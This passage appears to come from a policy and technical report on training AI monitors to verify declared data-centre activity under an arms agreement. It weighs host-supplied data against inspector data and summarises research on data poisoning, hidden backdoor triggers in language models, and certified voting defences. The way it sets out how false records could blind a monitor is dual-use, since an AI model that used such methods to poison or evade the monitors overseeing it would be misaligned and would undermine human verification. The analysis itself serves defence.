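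The inspectorate can give the host's average a weight w and its own average the rest, 1 − w. If the two averages are independent, the expected squared error of the combination is

w²(sH² + b²) + (1 − w)²sI²,

where sH and sI are the standard errors of the host's and the inspectorate's averages. Raising w brings in more of the host's error and lowering it brings in more of the inspectors'. The total is smallest where the two effects balance, at w(sH² + b²) = (1 − w)sI², which gives

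w = sI² / (sI² + sH² + b²).

*Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general formula for estimates that share some of their errors. With sI = 4 and sH = 1, the simple formula gives these results.

| Host's bias (MWh a day) | Best weight for the host's average | Typical error of the combined average (MWh) |
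|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 3.1 |
| 10.2 | 0.13 | 3.7 |

The inspectors' average alone has a typical error of 4 MWh. Adding the host's data cuts this error by three quarters if those data are unbiased, but by only about 7% if their bias is 10.2 MWh.

The formula also assumes that the inspectors' own average has no bias. If the inspectors relied on the operators' labels to decide which days counted as serving users, both averages could be wrong in the same direction, and no value of w would correct the error.

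### Setting the weight from the audit

Nobody outside State A knows the bias b. If inspectors assumed no bias and gave State A's data a weight of 0.94 when the real bias was 5 MWh, the combined average would typically be off by 4.8 MWh. At that weight, the combined average is typically less accurate than the inspectors' own data alone if the bias is above about 4.1 MWh.

Inspectors could estimate b from the gap between the two averages. But the gap contains the errors of both, so its standard error here is √(4² + 1²), or 4.1 MWh, and inspectors would know the bias less precisely than the quantity they set out to measure. Oberst and colleagues point out that, for a single quantity, no rule of this kind can beat the unbiased estimate at every level of bias. In one of their simulations, where the two estimates were equally precise, the simplest rule helped only when the bias was below about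 two standard errors. Most of the rules they compared did the most harm at three to five standard errors, where the bias is large enough to matter but still hard to detect. They had mainly medical studies in mind, where nobody chooses the bias, whereas a dishonest host that knew the rule could aim for the harmful range.

Another rule they examined is to test for bias and pool all the data if the test finds none. This resembles the nuclear practice of accepting the operators' figures unless they differ significantly from the inspectors'. The rule works badly for moderate biases. In State A's audit, the one-sided test would miss a bias of 5 MWh about half the time, and nearly all of that bias would then carry into the average.

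The audit measures bias more precisely than the gap between two averages does, because the real variation between days cancels out on the 40 site-days that both sides measured. The standard error of the average difference is 3.1 MWh, including an allowance for systematic error. The one-sided 5% test raises an alarm at 5.1 MWh and would detect a bias of 10.2 MWh about 95% of the time. If State A passes, inspectors still can't rule out a smaller bias, so the safe course is to set b at 10.2 MWh and give the host's average a weight of 0.13. The weight then depends on the bias the audit could have detected, and doesn't rise because the observed difference was small or the state has been cooperative.

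If the host is honest, this caution leaves a typical error of 3.5 MWh at a weight of 0.13, when 1.0 MWh was achievable. Inspectors can justify a higher weight only by auditing better. With 400 pairs instead of 40, the smallest bias they would catch 95% of the time falls to 7.0 MWh and the weight rises to 0.24. More pairs would barely help, because the systematic error of 2 MWh keeps the weight below about 0.27. If the parties halved that error by calibrating their meters against a common standard, 400 pairs would support a weight of 0.47. An honest host has some reason to help with this, since a monitor that fits its sites better should raise fewer false alarms.

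The 10.2 MWh figure applies to a bias spread evenly over every day. A host could instead concentrate its false readings in a few days, so inspectors should use the largest bias that could go undetected in their tests under any plausible pattern.

The formula gives a weight near zero to records that cannot be audited, because b has no upper limit for them. These records include the 10,000 site-days from before State A's first sealed meter, for which electricity bills can confirm only monthly totals. These site-days could reasonably get some weight in estimating average use, but none in training the monitor to recognize a normal day.

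### Weighting sources during training

Training a monitor means estimating thousands of numbers at once, too many to specify a separate bias for each, so the usual method is to weight the records. A model's loss on a record measures how far off its prediction was, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. An inspectorate can compute the average loss separately for each source, multiply each average by that source's weight and train the model to minimise the sum.

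Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, choose the weights by comparing each source with a small trusted reference set. Their measure, the discrepancy, is the largest gap that any model under consideration shows between its average loss on the source and its average loss on the reference set. If some model does well on the operators' data and badly on the inspectors', the discrepancy is large. The weights α₁, α₂ and so on add up to 1 and minimise

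Σ αᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ αᵢ²/mᵢ),

where dᵢ is the discrepancy of source i, mᵢ is the number of its records and λ is a setting tuned on the reference data. The first part favours sources that resemble the reference set, and the second favours using many records. If λ is very large, the method simply pools everything.

With State A as one source and 150 trusted examples as the other, the formula gives State A's data no weight once their discrepancy exceeds λ/√150, or about 0.08λ. Below that limit, the weight grows as the discrepancy shrinks. In Konstantinov and Lampert's experiments, their method did better than training on all the data and training on the reference set alone, for every type and amount of contamination they tried.

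The method assumes that the reference set is a random sample of the conditions in which the model will work, and that each source is consistent within itself. State A could exploit the second assumption. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the operators mislabel 400 of their 20,000 days, they change any model's average loss on the set by at most 0.02. Chance alone would move the average loss on 150 trusted days by about that much, so the comparison would miss the false labels. Treating each of the 40 data centres as a separate source helps if the 400 days all come from one site, where they would make up 80% of its 500 records, but not if the operators mislabel ten days at each site.

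Konstantinov and Lampert also describe two ways to compute the discrepancy when a source will not reveal its data, which could matter to a state with commercial secrets. One is to send the reference set to the source, but an inspected state that held the set could shape its records to match. The other is to keep the reference set private and send the source a series of mathematical queries about its data. Inspectors would then need proof that the state answered from the records it had declared.

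### Correcting the host's labels

Giving the operators' labels less weight in training reduces the influence of true labels as well as false ones. An inspectorate that has checked some labels on site could instead learn what kinds of errors the operators' labels contain and correct for them.

In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) correct for unreliable labels in three steps. They train a classifier on the untrusted labels, so it learns to imitate whoever wrote them. They then run it on the trusted examples and record how often it gives each label to each true class. Finally, they train a new model and pass its predictions through that table before comparing them with the untrusted labels.

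In State A's case, the imitation classifier might label 30% of confirmed training days as "serving users". The new model then allows for a 30% chance that a training day carries this false label, so a day that looks like training but is labelled "serving users" pulls it less far from the right answer.

The method can recover from severe label corruption. Using a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, Hendrycks and colleagues kept 5%, 10% or 25% of the labels as trusted and corrupted the rest at strengths from none to total. The method's average error was 6.9%, compared with 29.4% for training on the trusted examples alone and 42.6% for training on everything uncorrected. In State A, 150 confirmed labels among 20,150 would be less than 1%, well below the 5% minimum in these tests.

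A more serious problem is the assumption that whoever wrote the false labels knew no more about the true class than the record shows. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this reasonable because a noisy labelling process usually has no access to the truth. But State A's operators know the true class because they ran the machines. They could mislabel only the training runs they had disguised, and a table of average error rates for each class would reveal little about those runs. The assumption would also hold if the record alone determined the true class, but a disguise is meant to prevent that.

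#### Prediction-powered inference

A related approach estimates the host's bias from a random audit and subtracts it. When the cheap figures come from a machine-learning model, statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. An inspectorate can put the host's figures in the model's place and compute

estimate = average of all the host's figures − average paired difference.

For State A's power use, the host's average has a standard error of 1 MWh, and the average difference over 40 pairs has a random error of 15/√40, or 2.4 MWh. The combined error is about 2.6 MWh, which is lower than the inspectors' 4 MWh and doesn't depend on the size of the host's bias. Any systematic error in the inspectors' meters remains, but it would also affect their own average.

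The same correction works for a model's loss. Suppose a monitor gets 4% of the 20,000 site-days wrong by the operators' labels. On the 150 confirmed days, it gets 5% wrong by the operators' labels and 11% wrong by the inspectors'. The corrected error rate is 4 + (11 − 5), or 10%. An inspectorate can train the monitor to minimise that corrected rate instead of the 4%. But with only 150 confirmed days, the correction is uncertain by about two percentage points, so the monitor could fit chance features of those days.

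The method assumes that the operators treated the audited days like all the others, so, like the audit itself, it depends on choosing those days randomly and in secret. Even then, the correction protects only averages, and the 150 audited days might miss a few dozen false labels on a rare kind of day.

### When most of the data may be false

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows that inspectors can sometimes learn from a set of records even if most of them are false. In its "semi-verified" model, a learner has a few verified examples and a large set of records, of which an unknown share α is genuine and the rest could be anything.

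If half the records are false, the data alone may not show which half. State A's site-days might fall into two groups that look alike except that one uses 100 MWh more per day. The algorithm produces a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is close to the truth, and uses the verified examples to choose among them. The number of verified examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The method works because false records that resemble the honest ones can shift the answer only a little, while those that differ a lot form a separate cluster that the algorithm can set aside.

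The guarantee is weak for simple questions. For a single average, the error is on the order of σ/√α, where σ is the spread of the honest data and α is the fraction of records that are honest. With a spread of 50 MWh and half the records honest, that is about 70 MWh, whereas the inspectors already had an error of 4 MWh from their own 150 days. The method becomes useful when there are many quantities to learn at once. If the monitor describes each day by 10,000 power readings, one about every 9 seconds, the errors in the readings add up, and the total error of an average over 150 verified days could be as large as σ√(10,000/150), or about 8σ. The method's guaranteed error stays at about 1.4σ, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

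*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) addresses the low accuracy of these lists. Earlier algorithms could produce only inaccurate candidates, so a learner with a few trusted points had to choose among poor answers. The best way to combine the two kinds of data had been an open question.

Charikar and colleagues state that untrusted data cannot help without some assumption about them. They assume that the honest share is a random sample of the real behaviour. Records that are true but selectively supplied violate that assumption.

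### Why a low weight does not stop poisoning

With a host weight of 0.13 and a bias of 10.2 MWh, the combined average moves by only 1.3 MWh. But a host that wants to hide one kind of work only needs the monitor to be wrong on days the host chooses, even if the average barely moves, and a low weight gives much less protection against that.

Part of the reason is that weights can lose their effect during training. A weight determines how strongly training corrects the model for a mistake on a given record. A large neural network can keep adjusting until it fits almost all of its training data, including the false labels, which leaves few mistakes for the weights to affect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influenced deep networks early in training, but that this influence faded with further training if the network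 could separate the classes in its training data. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained this finding theoretically. A small re-test, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached consistent conclusions using invented two-dimensional data and a standard set of photographs.

Byrd and Lipton restored part of the weights' effect with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large internal numbers, and with batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network. They doubted that this was a sensible way to control the weighting, because nobody knows how much penalty produces a given weight. Weights behave more predictably in a simple model that can't fit every record. An inspectorate that relies on them should use the simplest adequate monitor and check that changing the weight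 on the host's data changes the monitor's scores.

A low weight also leaves the number of false records unchanged. It is safer to reduce that number by training on only a sample of the supplied data. If the inspectorate trained on a random tenth of State A's 20,000 site-days, 400 false labels would become about 40. The operators could get about 400 false labels into the sample by falsifying 4,000 days, but an audit would easily find that much falsification.

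### Shares and numbers

Whether the share or the number of false records matters more depends on what the host wants to achieve.

If the inspected state wants to make the monitor worse in general, the share of the training data that it supplies matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with varying proportions of random corruption. The damage to the models' performance on clean text was roughly proportional to ε^a, where ε is the corrupted share. They show that a smooth learning problem would normally give a = 2, in which case cutting the share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. Their measured exponents were not whole numbers, so they looked for a simpler model that would produce the same pattern.

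That simpler model is a regression that limits how much any one example can count. It is fitted to heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. The exponent depends on how much data there is for each quantity the model has to learn. With the tail parameter set at 3, it is 0.6 when data are limited and 1.33 when they are plentiful. Cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would then reduce the damage by a factor of 4 with limited data and about 21 with plentiful data. Dilution therefore helps, but it helps least where an inspectorate is likely to be short of data. The poisoned share also affects alarm thresholds, as Kimpson found with contaminated reference recordings.

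False examples can also plant a hidden trigger, which makes the monitor behave normally except when a particular feature is present. Tests that lack the feature won't reveal the problem. Whether the trigger takes hold depends more on the number of false examples than on their share of the training data.

#### The 250 documents

The best-known evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), for which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the larger ones received proportionally more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document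 contained a trigger phrase followed by meaningless text, so that a successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish when given the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

The trigger did not work with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they further trained finished models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, using between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples alongside the poisoned ones. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger, but the rate varied between runs.

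These results do not directly show how many false records it would take to corrupt a monitor that reads power meters. Every model tested was a language model, and the smallest was probably far larger than a monitor trained on 20,600 site-days would be. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, so corrupting a small monitor might take more false records. They also tested only a narrow set of behaviours, did not check whether triggers survive realistic safety training, and leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data.

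The closest evidence on a small numerical model may come from medicine. Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026) describes a 2018 study in which small, targeted changes to the data misdirected a regression model for the blood thinner warfarin.

#### When clean data make it worse

Inspectors' own clean examples may not counteract false ones supplied by a state. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean examples can strengthen the effect of false ones. In one experiment, the researchers added a white patch to the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They trained a small classifier on these images and on correct examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. It called a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 a 7 only 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%. Digits without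 a patch were almost never affected.

Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation for why adding clean examples can strengthen the effect of poisoned ones. In the poisoned examples, the patch and the digits 0 to 4 always appear together, so those examples alone don't establish which of them determines the label 7. Clean examples of the same digits rule out the digits, leaving the patch. The researchers found the same effect in language models. A model trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never showed the hidden behaviour they tested for, but with 100,000 clean examples added, it did so in 72% of its answers to prompts that contained the trigger.

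The effect needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, and it was strongest when the clean data closely matched the poisoned data in everything except the trigger and the behaviour. The inspectors' 600 site-days might match State A's data in this way. If State A's false labels were all on days with some distinctive feature in the power curve, accurately labelled days without the feature could teach the monitor to associate the false label with the feature. Nobody appears to have tested this on power data.

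Inspectors should test the monitor they intend to use, trained on the full mixture of the host's data and their own. Clarke and colleagues show that the host's data could seem harmless in a trial model trained on them alone and still cause harm in the mixture.

#### Finding the number for a particular monitor

An audit of training data needs a minimum number of false records to look for, and Souly and colleagues' result suggests a way to find it. The inspectorate could train copies of its own monitor on data with increasing numbers of false records until a copy starts to miss covert work, and repeat this with several kinds of falsification. It could then base the size of the audit on the smallest harmful number. If that number were 250 among 20,000 records, checking about 240 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If it were 50, the audit would need to check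 about 1,160.

The test would cover only the falsifications the inspectorate thought of. Hershkovitz concludes that no single layer of defence can reliably prevent poisoning, and recommends controls on data sources early in the development of a dataset and a model. For an inspectorate, that means classifying and auditing the host's records before deciding how much weight to give them.

### The case for using host data anyway

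Leaving out the host's data would remove these risks, but it would also make the monitor worse at recognising ordinary activity. State A's 40 data centres average 15 sealed-meter days each, or about two of each day of the week. The operators have 500 days of data per site, enough to show weekly cycles, seasonal cooling and a customer who runs a large job at the end of every month. An ordinary event that never appears in the inspectors' 15 days could look suspicious, much as idle time did in Kimpson's test.

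The host is often the only party with a long record of how a particular site behaves. Data from elsewhere may not substitute for that record, since Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers performed poorly on Kimpson's recordings.

Collecting that record independently would be slow. If an agreement on data centres allowed 50 inspector-days a year at each site, the cap for a reactor under nuclear safeguards, and an inspector could confirm one site-day per day of work, inspectors would confirm 2,000 site-days a year across State A's 40 sites. Matching the operators' 20,000 would take them ten years. Charikar and colleagues note that, more generally, a fixed budget can often buy either a small, accurate dataset or a large, less trustworthy one.

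A poorly fitted monitor also wastes inspectors' time on false alarms. The 40 sites produce 14,600 site-days a year. If the host's data cut false alarms from 3% of site-days to 1%, inspectors would have 146 a year to investigate instead of 438. They could use some of the time saved for the random audits that justify relying on the host's data.

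## Which parts of training and testing to keep free of supplied data

Giving State A's records a low weight limits how far they can move the monitor's averages, but it gives little protection against a few hundred false records aimed at one kind of work. Filtering may not catch them. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, most defences applied during training are largely ineffective when the poisoned examples look statistically normal. The inspectorate can instead keep supplied data out of certain steps. This only requires knowing who could have altered each record, which the source class shows, so the inspectorate doesn't have to recognise which records are false.

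The trusted set is the independently collected data that the inspectorate reserves for anchoring the training (giving the model reliable examples), testing the monitor and setting alarm thresholds. For State A, it is the 600 site-days of sealed-meter data. Any step that needs labels can use only the 150 site-days whose labels inspectors confirmed on site.

### Four isolation rules

The table runs from the loosest rule to the strictest. An inspectorate can adopt several at once.

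| Rule | What State A's data can still influence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use host data only in early training | Whatever the model retains from that stage | Enough independent data for the later stage |
| Train a separate model for each source | The model trained on that source | Each model learns from fewer examples |
| Keep a state's data out of the model that judges it | The models that judge other states | One model per state, with a poorer fit |
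| Keep host data out of test sets, alarm thresholds and release decisions | The training, but not the evidence that the monitor works | Scarce independent data that training can't also use |

Under the loosest rule, the monitor trains first on State A's 20,000 site-days and then only on inspectors' data, in the hope that the later examples correct errors learned from the earlier ones. Whether they can depends on how much of the model the later training changes. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning, describes a common arrangement in which a feature extractor summarises the raw input, a classifier draws a conclusion from the summary, and later training changes only the classifier. If the extractor had learned from State A's records to ignore a ripple in the power curve that distinguishes training from serving users, the classifier would never receive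 the ripple, however many accurate examples followed. Retraining the whole model would do better, although a planted trigger may still fade only slowly, as Souly and colleagues found. This rule therefore does very little to isolate the model from the host's data, and it suits data that have already passed an audit.

Training a separate model on each source keeps a false record from affecting more than one model. The inspectorate might train one monitor on State A's records and another on the trusted set, and could then discard the first without changing the second. But a model trained on only 150 confirmed labels may be too crude to use alone.

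To keep each state's data out of the model that judges it, an inspectorate with ten member states would train ten monitors, each on the trusted set and the records of the other nine states. State A could then no longer use its records to make its own monitor overlook things. But A's records would still train State B's monitor, and B's would train A's, so the rule gives poor protection against allies who do this for each other. Rivals could also exploit the rule. In a two-state agreement, for example, B could leave some ordinary kinds of work out of the records used to train A's monitor, so that A's ordinary work looked suspicious.

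#### Independent tests and thresholds

Developers usually draw their test data at random from everything they have. In *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation*, Anderson, Stewart and colleagues (2023) explain that this suits nuclear monitoring badly because the data are sparse, the important events are rare, and the errors are often not random. Supplied data can also dominate a random sample. A random tenth of all 20,600 site-days would contain about 2,000 of the operators' records and 60 of the inspectors', so the score would mostly measure how well the monitor agreed with the operators.

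Independent thresholds are less precise because they are based on few site-days. Suppose the inspectorate sets the alarm threshold at the highest score among the 150 confirmed site-days. On average, about one ordinary site-day in 151 will exceed it, which means about 97 false alarms among the 14,600 site-days a year at State A's data centres. With only 150 confirmed site-days, there is a 5% chance that the true rate is 2% or more, which would mean at least 290 false alarms a year.

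The inspectorate can't then use those 150 days to estimate the false-alarm rate independently, because it chose the threshold to suit them. Repeated testing on one set causes a similar problem. Anderson and colleagues warn that it leaks information from the test into development and inflates the expected performance. Suppose developers build 20 versions of the monitor, each with a true miss rate of 10%, and test them all on the same 60 violations. If the versions make independent mistakes, the luckiest will typically miss about two of the 60, or 3%, and the developers will probably release that one. A separate team could hold the test set and limit how often developers may use it.

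Host data should also never turn a failed test into a pass. The inspectorate can still run the monitor on State A's records to learn about sites it has never measured, as long as a good result on those records doesn't count towards release.

If an inspectorate can follow only one of the four rules, it should keep its tests, thresholds and release decisions independent of the inspected state. An independent test can show that bad training data have weakened the monitor, while a test set supplied by that state can hide the weakness. Even an independent test can miss a hidden trigger, so protection against triggers has to come from limiting how much of the monitor any one state can influence.

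### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training examples into separate groups, trains one model on each group and lets the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a group based only on that example, so adding one never moves another to a different group. Inserting or deleting an example therefore affects at most one model. Altering an example counts as a deletion and an insertion, so it can affect two.

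Each vote that changes sides narrows the margin by two, because the leading answer loses a vote and the runner-up gains one. If an attacker can reach m models, the result is safe when

margin > 2m.

Levine and Feizi's rule assigns each record to a model individually, which would spread State A's 20,000 site-days across every model. An inspectorate should group the data by supplying state instead. If ten states supply data and each state's records train five models, there would be 50 models, and each of State A's five would train on data from eight of its 40 data centres.

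The models then vote 32 to 18 that a day's power use at one site fits the declared type of work. If State A had corrupted all five models that its data reached, the honest result would still have been at least 27 to 23. The answer would be the same because the margin of 14 exceeds 2 × 5 = 10. If State A's data had reached seven models, the honest result could have been a tie, which a cautious inspectorate would count as an alarm. With eight models, it could have been 24 to 26, and false records could have prevented an alarm.

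The inspectorate can make this calculation without knowing whether State A falsified anything, but it has to count allied states together. If State A's data reached five models and an ally's data reached five others, the two states could change ten votes, and only a margin above 20 would be safe. A vote of 28 to 22 would not be safe even against State A alone, so inspectors would need other evidence about that day.

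The guarantee also requires that the models share nothing the host could influence. Levine and Feizi built on an earlier method that rescaled every group's images with constants from the whole training set, which would have let each record affect every model. They noticed this and recalculated the constants within each group. In State A's case, a feature extractor trained on every state's records would break the guarantee in the same way. A safe margin also doesn't mean that the answer is right, since all 32 models could share an error that nobody planted or receive a falsified live reading.

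#### Grouping by supplier

The closest precedent for grouping by state comes from federated learning, in which suppliers keep their data, train on them locally and send a central server only their changes to the model. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (*FLCert*, 2022) divided 1,000 simulated suppliers of handwritten digits into 500 groups by identity numbers that the suppliers could not change after registering. With 100 malicious suppliers, 81% of test images were both correctly classified and provably beyond the attackers' influence. With a single model trained in the standard way, one malicious supplier reduced that figure to zero.

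The 81% figure applies when all the suppliers have similar data. When the researchers made the suppliers' data less alike, as different states' data would be, the best figure was 74%. An arms agreement would also have far fewer than 1,000 suppliers. In a test where models had to recognise the movements of 30 smartphone users, one version could still guarantee some answers with up to eight malicious users, but it needed 500 overlapping groups of two and much more computation.

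Cao and colleagues also tested a server with 100 clean examples of its own. This gave the highest guaranteed accuracy when few suppliers were malicious, which is encouraging for an inspectorate with 150 confirmed site-days.

#### What voting costs

Each model learns from only part of the data, so adding models makes each one weaker. The table gives some of Levine and Feizi's results. A "change" is one inserted or deleted record, except in the last two rows, where it is one false label.

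| Task | What could be false | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that half the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Whole records | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs in ten categories | Whole records | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs in ten categories | Whole records | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs in ten categories | Labels only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| Photographs in ten categories | Labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

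For photographs, dividing whole records among 250 models instead of 50 reduced both accuracy and protection. The label-only results are much better because Levine and Feizi assumed the images were genuine, so every model could learn from all of them without labels and then use only its own group's labels. Sealed meters would put an inspectorate in a similar position, because it could trust the readings but not the labels. This is a reason to install the meters widely even if inspectors have no time to confirm more labels.

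Voting among models trained on separate shares of the data works badly when data are scarce. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, tested it on sorting a network of scientific papers into seven categories. Dividing the labels among 80 models cut accuracy from about 79% to about 40%. With 281 models, each would have had an average of four labelled papers. Accuracy stayed high when each model labelled more papers itself and learned from those labels.

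The guarantee also holds when every model uses data known to be clean. An inspectorate could therefore give all 50 models the 150 confirmed site-days. It must not share the other 450 sealed-meter days and their copied labels across all the models, because State A could then influence all 50 through the labels.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied voting to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, dividing 50,000 examples of software tool use among 500 copies of a small model. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training. In the median test case, an attacker would have had to corrupt at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to force a different valid tool call. Running the 500 models one after another on a single chip took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one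 model. That is too slow for a chatbot, but an inspectorate could score State A's 40 sites at that speed in 100 minutes a day.

Ghitu and Wicker also attacked a vote among 20 models by corrupting a tenth of the training data, far more than their guarantee covers. The vote still lowered the attack's success rate, in one case from 49% to 6%. Grouping by state relies on the guarantee, which is stronger evidence than this result against an adversary who adapts.

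*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting's guarantee also covers hidden triggers, provided that a trigger has no effect on models that never saw poisoned data. There may be little room for a fundamentally better defence. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection if its models learn as efficiently as possible from their data, although this rests on an unproven conjecture. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by using each example in several models according to a fixed plan.

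### Violations that no host will supply

A test set also needs examples of violations, which inspectors can either stage or simulate.

Inspectors could stage a violation by running a real training job at a cooperating data centre, declaring it as serving users, disguising it as a cheating operator might, and recording it with a sealed meter. The recording would contain the quirks of real machines. But *Safeguards-Informed Hybrid Imagery Dataset* (Rutkowski, Gastelum and colleagues, 2021) describes real-world staging of safeguards images as costly and limited in scope, and the same is probably true of power readings. Staging violations at State A's own sites would also show its operators which disguises inspectors had thought of. Using a data centre elsewhere would reveal less, but its machines might behave differently.

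Simulation can cheaply produce thousands of examples, including disguises that would not be allowed at any real site. It is still uncommon in this field. *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2023), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes the use of synthetic data in international security as mostly experimental.

Sandia National Laboratories has trained image models on synthetic data and tested them on real data. Because real safeguards data are generally unavailable to researchers, *But it Looks so Real!* (Gastelum, Shead and Marshall) describes a large set of computer-generated pictures of uranium hexafluoride cylinders, mixed with pictures of distracting objects. A Sandia poster, *Using Object Detection to Train Better Image Classifiers*, puts the published collection at more than a million images, including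 some real ones. Performance on the real test images differed between two styles of cylinder, which an average over both styles would have hidden. In 2024, Shead was still working on ways to make synthetic and real images look more alike to a model (*Reducing the Feature Distance between Real and Synthetic Data*).

A monitor could also learn to recognise the simulator instead of the violation. If every simulated example in State A's training set is a violation and every real one is ordinary, the monitor can score well by detecting power curves that are too smooth. The inspectorate should therefore simulate ordinary days as well. It makes sense to train mainly on simulated violations and save the staged ones for the final test. Sandia's researchers used synthetic and real images in the same order.

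#### What 60 staged violations can prove

Suppose inspectors stage 60 violations and the monitor catches them all. A monitor that misses 5% of such violations would have a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of passing this test, so at 95% confidence inspectors could rule out a miss rate of 5% but not one slightly lower. If the monitor had missed one of the 60, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 7.7%. To show at the same confidence level that the miss rate is below 1%, inspectors would need 299 staged violations without a miss.

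The upper limit on the miss rate is higher for each kind of violation than for all of them together. If the 60 exercises cover four disguises equally, detecting all 15 violations with a given disguise is still consistent with a miss rate as high as 18% for that disguise. All these figures also assume that future violations will resemble the staged ones, but a host will try to make them different.

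Checking a monitor's reasoning cannot replace more exercises. Anderson and colleagues describe a model that was given spectrograms, pictures of a signal's frequencies over time. Software that shows which parts of an image influenced a decision sometimes highlighted the vertical stripes that experts expected, even though the model had classified the pictures as curtains.

### When supplied data prove false

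Return to the case in which inspectors discover, in the third year, that one of State A's sites falsified 300 site-days. The manifests identify the versions of the monitor that learned from them, but how much the inspectorate has to retrain depends on the isolation rule it chose:

- If it used host data only in early training, it has to repeat everything from that stage onwards, because each later stage built on what the model had already learned.
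- If it trained one model on all the data, it has to retrain that model and reset its threshold.
- If it grouped sites and states for voting, the site reached one model of the 50. The inspectorate can switch off that model, or all five of State A's, and the others can continue voting while it investigates.

Deleting only the 300 records known to be false would leave in any that inspectors had missed. It is safer to withdraw everything the same people could have altered and keep it out until an audit clears it.

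Retraining from scratch without the withdrawn records is the most reliable way to remove their influence. Levine and Feizi fix the order of the examples and the random choices in training, so the same data always produce the same model. An inspectorate that did this would get the same model as if State A had never supplied those records. For models too large to retrain, researchers are developing "unlearning" methods, which adjust a finished model to remove the effect of particular examples. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) proposes a single framework for certifying both unlearning and resistance to poisoning. Without a certificate of unlearning, a trigger could remain in the model even if inspectors' tests no longer set it off. An inspectorate whose monitor is small enough to retrain has little reason to rely on approximate unlearning.

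Even full retraining does not undo all the effects of false records. Engineers may have chosen the monitor's design after studying those records, and their choices would remain. The old monitor may also have cleared days that the new one would flag. If the false records entered at the end of the first year, the inspectorate would need to rescore two years of live data, or 29,200 site-days. Rescoring would be easy if the inspectorate had kept the readings, but visiting a site to find out what its machines were doing 18 months earlier would be much harder.

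### The host's objection

State A is likely to object that a monitor trained without its records will misclassify its normal operations. The objection is fair, because at the false-alarm rates in the earlier example, State A's operators would have to explain 292 more ordinary days a year.

The rules exclude only the data State A supplied, so the inspectorate can still train on the days inspectors recorded with sealed meters at State A's 40 data centres. It can also use the confirmed days to set a threshold specifically for State A. The main problem is that 15 days of metering per site misses some ordinary events.

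Inspectors could fill those gaps by witnessing the events. If operators say that a customer runs a large job at the end of every month, an inspector can observe one, confirm the work and add that day's data to the training data. Because the operators chose the occasion, inspectors can use such data to train the monitor to recognize the pattern, but shouldn't use it to estimate how common the pattern is. They should also watch for covert work on other days that imitates the pattern.

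Operators can also use their records to explain an alarm after it happens. Inspectors can check that explanation against other evidence, and it affects only that alarm. Training on the same records could prevent every similar alarm, including those that inspectors should have investigated.

The parties could test the objection by running two monitors, one trained with the host's records and one without, on independently confirmed days. The current 150 days are too few to settle the matter, because a 3% false-alarm rate would produce only about four or five alarms and a 1% rate only one or two. If State A believed its argument, it would have good reason to allow more confirmed days.

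### Confidentiality and consent

Training a monitor on one state's data to judge another could also expose the first state's secrets. Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and generally prevents it from passing what it learns in one state to others. It was written in 1972, before anyone had to decide whether a trained model counts as passing on information. Cinà and colleagues list extracting private information about a system's data among the aims of attackers. If State B could query a monitor trained on State A's records without limit, it might learn something about how A's data centres work.

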